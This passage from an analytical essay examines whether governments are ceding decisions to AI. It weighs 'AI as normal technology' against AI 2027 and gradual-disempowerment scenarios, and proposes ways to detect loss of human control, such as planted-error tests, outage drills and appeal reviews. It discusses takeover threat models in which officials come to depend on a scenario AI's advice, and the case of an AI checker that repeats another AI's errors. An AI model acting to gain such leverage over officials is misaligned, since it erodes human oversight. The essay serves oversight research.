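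Government probably has more of the obstacles that are hard to remove. Tech Policy Press' *Why Generative AI Isn't Transforming Government Yet* calls the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed in the public sector structural, though its author admits that the review behind this was not representative. When supporters of AI 2027 ask what 2027 will look like, Narayanan and Kapoor make the usefully bold prediction that it will look pretty much like 2025.

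### Slow change and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that change will be slow and that people will stay in control, but they accept that someone could coherently believe only one of these claims. Figures on uptake can support only the claim about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that this would not make AI like earlier technologies. Gradual disempowerment could easily take the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

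They would control AI through audits, monitoring, limits on what each system can reach, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong, rather than by having officials approve each decision. They argue that companies will want these safeguards because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. If approval is required, they think, either officials will end up approving decisions without real scrutiny, or the system will lose out to a less safe one that skips approval. This is close to what the writers on disempowerment say.

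This argument is less convincing for a government. A shop whose AI overcharges loses customers, but a benefits office whose AI wrongly refuses claims saves money, and the claimants can't go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to correct the problems that markets don't, but here the regulator and the office it regulates may answer to the same minister. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition between states gives governments their strongest reason to delegate to AI there.

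### An adviser who needs no new factory

Someone who expects a fast takeover can accept that factories were slow to adopt electricity and deny that AI will spread as slowly. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI that reads memos, joins calls and answers in plain English could replace a human adviser in an office that otherwise stays the same. People who work on AI often call such a system a drop-in worker. A drop-in adviser would need even less preparation, because a minister can consult it without giving it access to her department's computers.

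The published statistics would miss a group as small as a few hundred senior officials, and even complete logs of chatbot use might not reveal it. If the three million people with access to the Pentagon's platform each asked one question a week, the platform would receive 600,000 questions every working day. If 300 senior officials each asked 20 questions a day, they would add only 1% to that traffic, and an analyst wouldn't notice unless she knew whose questions to look for.

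The two accounts also differ on where AI improves. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, in AI 2027 a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated use in the real world. If AI can improve mostly inside a laboratory, slow uptake outside doesn't delay its progress, and officials' lukewarm response to the chatbots of 2025 is weak evidence of how they would treat far better AI.

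Unreliability was one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main reasons to doubt that agents would soon automate real work, but that reason has become weaker. In May 2026 they and three colleagues wrote in the pair's newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, of mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of task for very long periods, with little or no help, without getting stuck or confused. But they don't think better AI should change anyone's mind about the speed of its effects, just as supporters of AI 2027 don't think slow uptake of weaker AI should. To settle this, one would have to measure how long governments take to make serious use of a new ability, and whether that delay shrinks as AI improves.

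Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers did. This is some evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't refute it, since people often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about an earlier test. Even if the prediction is correct, officials could still come to depend on AI. In AI 2027, officials use Agent-5 mostly because its advice helps them beat their rivals, which they see as in their interest.

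The drop-in reply works for advice but is much weaker for the later steps. A senator can start taking an AI's advice tonight, but the scenario's industrial zones need laws, contracts, land and electricity, and all the speed limits apply to them. Even to advise well, an AI would have to learn things that nobody has written down, such as which official will quietly block a plan, though it could learn them quickly if half the cabinet talked to it for hours a day. So slow uptake is some evidence against the scenario's robot factories in 2028, but almost none against the earlier step in which officials come to rely on the AI.

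### Slowness as the danger

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) sees the US government's slow adoption of AI as itself a risk. She argues that the government is falling behind private companies and will probably fall further behind. Private job advertisements are about four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and agencies lack technical staff, modern computer systems and simple purchasing procedures. She describes two bad outcomes. In one, the government becomes too weak to supervise AI companies, so they are left to regulate themselves. In the other, a crisis or a sudden change of priorities makes the government adopt powerful AI in a hurry, with little testing and few people who understand it. By then the systems would be more capable and more likely to act alone, and the government might have fewer suppliers to choose from.

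Vaintrob writes that if AI improves at a faster than linear rate, a government that stays a fixed time behind will face a growing gap. This is true of the difference in capability but not necessarily of the ratio. Suppose AI becomes twice as capable every year and the government is always two years behind. When companies' AI scores 4, the government's scores 1. Four years later the scores are 64 and 16. The difference has grown from 3 to 48, but the companies' AI is still four times as capable. With steady doubling, the ratio gets worse only if the delay grows. Vaintrob gives reasons it might, including that companies build on their early gains and that agents may be especially hard to use in government.

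Narayanan and Kapoor share some of her worry. They warn that if agencies move too slowly, private companies will end up providing basic government functions with less accountability, and they note that people already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules. In a slide from a talk in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan contrasts "hasty adoption" with "runaway bureaucracy" and asks whether legitimacy comes from procedures or competence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), he and Kapoor describe how decades of added procedures and veto points have tempted American presidents to act alone on AI. They are discussing the regulation of AI companies, but slow procurement could tempt a president in the same way.

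Commenters on Vaintrob's essay thought her remedy could cause the problem it was meant to prevent. If ministries can't function without a company's AI, politicians who restrict that company hurt themselves. Vaintrob suggests that Microsoft may already benefit from the government's reliance on it, and one commenter asked why AI companies would be any different. Government contracts would also bring those companies money. And a more capable government is little gain for people it works against. According to the Niskanen Center's *AI in Government*, similar dependence followed the move to cloud computing, when many became locked into a single supplier's products, which still limit their choices.

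Vaintrob acknowledges some of this, writing that steady adoption could lead officials to want more automation than they can handle safely. She answers that a government without skilled staff is at even greater risk, because it can't test what it buys or judge the alternatives. She would hire more experts and keep decisions about buying AI separate from decisions about regulating it.

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic partly supports each side. The department depended on Claude enough to keep it in Maven during a war while looking for a replacement, but still punished the company. It could do so because other companies sell similar AI. The critics' fear is most justified where there is only one supplier, or where nobody remembers how to do the work without AI, and either can happen whether adoption is early or late.

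### Chatbots for a dollar and exam grades in a pandemic

Commenters also complained that Vaintrob gives no evidence that gradual adoption is safer than a rush. Two cases of sudden adoption provide a little evidence on this question, as long as we distinguish having access to AI from handing decisions over to it.

US federal agencies have expanded access to chatbots quickly without any crisis. In August 2025 OpenAI offered them its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and by the end of December both the health department and the Pentagon had given their staff chatbots. The chatbots didn't change who signs off on decisions, so their spread doesn't test the idea that a crisis makes governments hand decisions over to AI.

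Exam grading in England in 2020 provides a better test. In March the government closed schools because of the pandemic and cancelled exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, designed a formula that set most A-level grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of the pupils. University places depend on these grades. When they came out on 13 August, about 39% were lower than the teachers had estimated. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government let them have the grades their teachers had estimated instead.

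The formula used ordinary statistics, not modern AI, but it set hundreds of thousands of grades without an official considering each pupil. A government that would normally have spent years debating such a change made it in five months. It also made the avoidable mistake of giving teachers' estimates more weight in small classes, which favoured private schools. Both the speed and the mistake fit Vaintrob's fear of a rush.

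The quick reversal fits Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in institutions, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations, and the teachers' grades were already on file. A benefits agency sends out its mistakes one letter at a time, to people who don't know each other. If software has decided its claims for ten years, the agency has no human decisions on file to go back to. Vaintrob recommends backup systems and staff who can take over when automation fails, and the exam case is a good argument for both.

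She also proposes teams of experts outside government, ready to join it in an emergency. A commenter replied that the government would still have to approve them, buy their tools and train its own staff during the crisis. Ofqual avoided most of these steps by designing the formula itself. But a rushed system that worked well would have attracted much less attention, so we can't tell from one famous failure how often crises lead to rushed automation.

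### What could refute a scenario without dates

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable for gradual disempowerment, so no amount of delay can refute it. This is less evasive than it sounds, since ten years of cyclists safely crossing a bridge wouldn't refute an engineer's warning that it will collapse under forty tonnes. But Kulveit and colleagues, like the engineer, have to say what evidence would prove them wrong.

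Kulveit and colleagues make a conditional claim: once AI supplies much of a state's money, labour and force, the government will respond less to its citizens, even if every AI does as it is told. A democracy that met this condition and stayed responsive would refute the claim. AI would do most of its administrative work and AI companies would pay most of its taxes, yet newly elected governments would still change what agencies did, and policy would follow public opinion as closely as before. Since a defender could always reply that the decline will come later, Kulveit and colleagues would have to commit in advance to a threshold and a period, such as three elections after AI companies begin to supply half of all revenue.

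Even then, a slow decline in how often the majority gets its way would be hard to detect. Researchers could take policy questions from opinion polls and count how often policy matched the majority's view. Suppose it did so on 60% of 200 questions before the change and 50% of 200 afterwards. That fall is about twice the standard error, so it would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. To detect a fall of five points, they would need almost 800 questions from each period. The political scientist Martin Gilens assembled about 1,800 such questions for the United States from 1981 to 2002, or roughly 80 a year. At that rate, detecting a five-point fall would take about ten years of polling before the change and ten after it.

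The steps of the argument are easier to test than the whole, because testing them doesn't require waiting for an AI-run state. Kulveit and colleagues say that governments can't hold back from delegating to AI because those that do will lose to competitors. If countries that strictly limit AI in government are as rich and secure over the next decade as those that don't, the argument loses its reason for thinking delegation is hard to resist. The claim that governments neglect people they don't need is already partly testable. Revenue from natural resources, which makes governments less dependent on their citizens, has had no appreciable effect on whether democracies fall. This counts against the scenario more than slow uptake does.

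## Early signs that governments are losing control of delegated decisions

Opinion polls could take about ten years to show that a government had begun to ignore its voters, so earlier warnings would help. Kulveit and colleagues propose three political measures: the complexity of legislation, the influence of democratic mechanisms, and AI's part in law, policy and security. All three are worth knowing but hard to use.

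Some writers treat the complexity of the law as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. But the law was growing long before AI could write any of it. US federal regulations filled about 23,000 pages in 1960 and about 186,000 in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. If they reach 250,000 pages by 2035, the page count won't show whether AI was responsible. AI could also make a long law easier to follow.

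Testing people would be better than counting pages. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that people have less power over a system when they are less able to predict its behavior. Each year, researchers could describe a household to 200 adults and ask them to work out, with and without an AI's help, what benefits it is entitled to. If the unaided answers got steadily worse while the assisted ones stayed good, people would be coming to depend on AI to know their rights.

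AI use in lawmaking is hard to measure because people don't have to disclose it. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI in 2023, and that a fifth of staff in American state legislatures reported using AI by the end of 2024. The Brazilian law was a city ordinance in Porto Alegre about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it didn't tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after they had passed it unanimously. The council still controlled the decision, because a councillor asked for the text, the council voted for it, and a later council can repeal it.

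Loss of control is even harder to detect in the security forces, because they keep most of the relevant records secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until it is gone. It calls for a formal definition of the problem and suggests that measurements repeated over several years might then reveal a decline before control is lost.

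Political scientists already disagreed about how well democratic mechanisms work. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used Gilens's collection of poll questions to study whose opinions American policy follows. They found that average citizens' opinions had almost no independent effect once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time, which could easily be chance. If Gilens and Page are right, average voters had little influence to lose to AI. Researchers would have to settle this dispute, or at least take a side, before they could say how far governments' responsiveness to voters had fallen.

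### When delegation becomes loss of control

A town council that lets AI issue every parking permit has not lost control if the next council can take the job back. The arrangement does not disempower voters who chose it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the danger is that people may later grow dependent on the systems and lose any practical way to contest or replace them.

One way to measure loss of control is to estimate how long a newly elected government would need to reverse the delegation. Two agencies that delegate equally can differ greatly on this measure, depending on how many trained officials they keep. In an invented example, an agency's AI decides a million claims a year, and the new government wants people to take over the work again, at half an hour per claim. At 1,500 working hours a year each, that takes about 333 trained officials. If each official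 can train two more every six months, an agency that kept 40 would have 120 after six months and 360 after a year. An agency that kept only two would need two and a half years, which is most of a four-year term.

A shortage of officials able to make decisions without AI may begin before the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace, and a civil service could cut its training courses for the same reason. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI agents affect people's incentive to learn. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the particular case. This work is theoretical and includes no data from actual agencies, but it is a good reason to watch how many officials still learn to decide cases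 themselves.

### Counting who decides

There is no widely accepted measure of how far AI has reduced people's ability to shape decisions, as Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, acknowledge in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They borrow one from the mathematics of voting. A group is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive group is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. They would track how minimal decisive groups are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

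On a five-person licensing board that decides by majority, any three members can decide the outcome, and no smaller group can. If two of the seats go to copies of one AI that always vote alike, the copies need only one human on their side, while the humans can overrule them only if all three agree. Counting seats would not reveal how much influence the humans had lost, because they would still hold most of them.

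The measure works less well for a ministry. If only the minister can legally sign, she is formally a decisive group of one, whether she studies every file or signs whatever the AI gives her. To apply the measure, a researcher would already have to know who actually decides. Moon and Boudreaux also describe an end state in which a single minimal group settles every question. An absolute monarch who used no AI would fit that description too, so it matters whether the group contains any people.

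People can also lose control while keeping every vote, if AI chooses the options they vote on. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* raises the same concern about chatbots that summarise a policy area for an official, because they leave things out and present some views as the consensus. These flaws matter more when everybody uses the same chatbot. If five independent advisers each have a 30% chance of overlooking the best option, all five will overlook it about once in 400 decisions. If five officials instead rely on the same answer from one AI with a 30% chance of overlooking it, all five will overlook it 30% of the time.

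In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Such an audit would have to examine how an office uses the model as well as the model itself, since a minister could consult the same chatbot as one of ten advisers or listen only to it.

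Other attempts measure something slightly different. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index with 29 indicators specific to AI and 88 about the general health of a democracy. The index may be a fair way to estimate which countries are vulnerable, but a country with weak courts could score badly without using any AI in government. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a measure of the power that different groups have to shape AI. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in individual users' feedback on Claude, but the researchers don't know why.

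### What the public registers leave out

The US inventories of high-impact AI are the most useful record so far because they cover safeguards. The Office of Management and Budget asks agencies whether each high-impact use in full operation has a fail-safe, trained operators and an appeal process. Most of these questions are multiple choice. The inventories have no field for how many decisions a system makes, how often officials overrule it or how many cases it closes without them.

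OMB's rules also hide some of the uses that matter most to the scenarios. Agencies can report common office uses once, however many offices have them. These include drafting briefings, summarising long reports and prioritising email, which determine much of what a senior official reads. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Australia's Robodebt might not have appeared. OMB requires an identifying number for each use, but agencies may delete the numbers from the published version, which makes it much harder to follow a system from year to year.

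US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact uses of AI or stop those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and that NASA said it had removed its own. This is modest evidence of control, because officials switched AI off when a rule required it, though these systems were probably not hard to give up.

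Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. Both decisions may have been correct, since office software isn't usually used to make decisions about people's rights. But if the national total of high-impact systems falls next year, agencies could appear to have taken decisions back from AI when they had only reclassified some software. The departments of justice, health and homeland security had not published updated inventories when FedScoop checked.

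Missing answers also make the counts hard to interpret. AI Analytics counts only 16 uses with an appeal process, apparently out of the 445 high-impact uses. It rightly treats a blank as "not stated", because an agency may hear appeals and fail to report it. FedScoop found that Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses by April. So either the count of 16 predates those answers or many of them were something other than yes.

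Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, collects more useful information but covers fewer systems. Its records describe how a tool fits into a decision, how often officials use it, what they review and how people can appeal. Officials write the answers in their own words, which makes them hard to aggregate, and nobody has to publish the share of recommendations that officials reject. The government made the register compulsory for its departments in February 2024. It held only 33 records in January 2025 but has grown since. It mainly covers tools that deal with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, so a chatbot that briefs a minister may not need a record.

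Surveys fill some of the gaps, but not reliably. GovExec (2026) reported a survey in which 84% of respondents said their agencies had documented policies for escalating problems with AI agents, and 29% said they had a documented procedure for switching agents off. The 29% figure is probably the source of the claim that fewer than a third of agencies have a "kill switch". GovExec produced the survey with ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents and gains if agencies feel unprepared. In a survey of 100 federal technology managers reported by MeriTalk, 94% said their organisations were prepared on security and oversight, but only 35% had defined human review or escalation. The gap between 84% and 35% is too large to be explained by chance alone, so the questions probably differed. "Escalation" may also mean anything from a tested procedure to a paragraph in a policy document.

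### Eight signs to watch

In the table, "slow" means gradual disempowerment and "fast" means a scenario like AI 2027. The first three signs show delegation, which voters may have wanted. The other five are more direct evidence of whether people could still correct the AI or do without it.

| Sign | Where to look | Known now | Change that would matter | Scenario | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
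| Laws remove human sign-off | Statutes | Britain has let computers make benefit decisions since 1998 | Removal for decisions that need judgement, with no way back | Slow | The decision is simple arithmetic |
| More cases closed without a person | Agencies' case records | No national figures in the US or UK | A steep rise in refusals, not just approvals | Slow; fast if it takes months | Simpler rules or easier cases |
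| AI oversees AI | Audit plans and logs | The UAE plans to log its agents centrally, with AI and human auditors | People stop checking a sample themselves | Both | AI finds faults that people miss |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | Override rates, with seeded tests | No regular published results | The share caught falls year after year | Both | The planted errors got harder |
| Appeals don't reach a human | Registers, tribunal records | The US form asks only whether an appeal process exists | Software rejects appeals with no further step | Slow | Software fixes obvious mistakes first |
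| Offices can't work through an outage | Drills and real failures | Ireland's health service fell back on paper in 2021 | Essential decisions stop until the AI returns | Slow | The service never existed on paper |
| Fewer staff can do the task | Staff records, unaided tests | No regular published figures | Too few remain to train replacements | Slow | Nobody needs the task any more |
| Senior officials rely on one supplier | Contracts, anonymous surveys | The Pentagon kept Claude in use while seeking a replacement | Officials have no independent source of advice | Fast, or a coup | One product is simply better |

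A single sign proves little. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make a decision that an official could make, as long as an official is responsible for running the computer. This did not make Britain an AI-run state, because the computers mostly applied rules that parliament and ministers had written. The same clause would matter much more if the department used it to let a model judge whether a claimant was telling the truth.

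Planted errors are needed because a low override rate could mean either that the system is good or that reviewers are inattentive. But planted errors test only whether reviewers notice a mistake. A comment on *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that oversight also fails when people see the problem and don't act, perhaps because they fear liability or the organisation responds slowly. Testers could therefore wait until somebody fixes the planted error and record how many days that took.

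A government can stage an outage to test whether its staff can still make decisions without AI, which is a harsher test than any survey. In May 2021, the Irish health service shut down its computer systems after criminals attacked them. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating patients with pen and paper, and restoring all the servers took until September. A benefits agency could switch off its AI for one announced day a year, have staff decide that day's urgent claims, and publish how many they finished and how many they got right. The agency would lose a day's productivity. If it said that even one day was impossible, that would show more about its dependence on AI than most of its inventory of AI systems does.

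Only the last sign in the table would be likely to appear first in the fast scenario, because case records, appeals and staffing can't show whose advice ministers take.

### When appeals fall by half

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 disability claims a year, 10,000 of them wrongly. For simplicity, assume that only wrongly refused claimants appeal, that 40% of them do, and that they always win. The agency hears 4,000 appeals a year. It then hands the decisions to AI and moves the first stage of appeals to a chatbot. It still refuses 100,000 claims a year, but appeals fall to 2,000.

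The minister says that the AI makes half as many mistakes, while a charity for disabled people says that claimants have given up appealing. Either explanation could account for the 2,000 appeals. Wrong refusals could have fallen from 10,000 to 5,000, with 40% of those people still appealing, or doubled to 20,000, with the chatbot discouraging so many people that only 10% appealed. If the minister is right, delegation has improved the service and people can still contest its decisions. If the charity is right, twice as many people suffer from mistakes and most of them have lost any practical way to object.

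The success rate of appeals can't show whether the minister or the charity is right, since it is 100% in both cases. Experienced officials could find out by deciding 500 randomly chosen refusals again without seeing the AI's reasons. They should find about 25 mistakes if the minister is right and about 100 if the charity is. At half an hour per case, the review would take 250 hours, which any large agency can spare.

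But the agency needs officials who can still decide a claim without AI help. If none are left, it might ask a second AI to do the checking. If that AI had learned from the first one's decisions, it could repeat the same mistakes, find almost nothing wrong and appear to confirm what the minister said.
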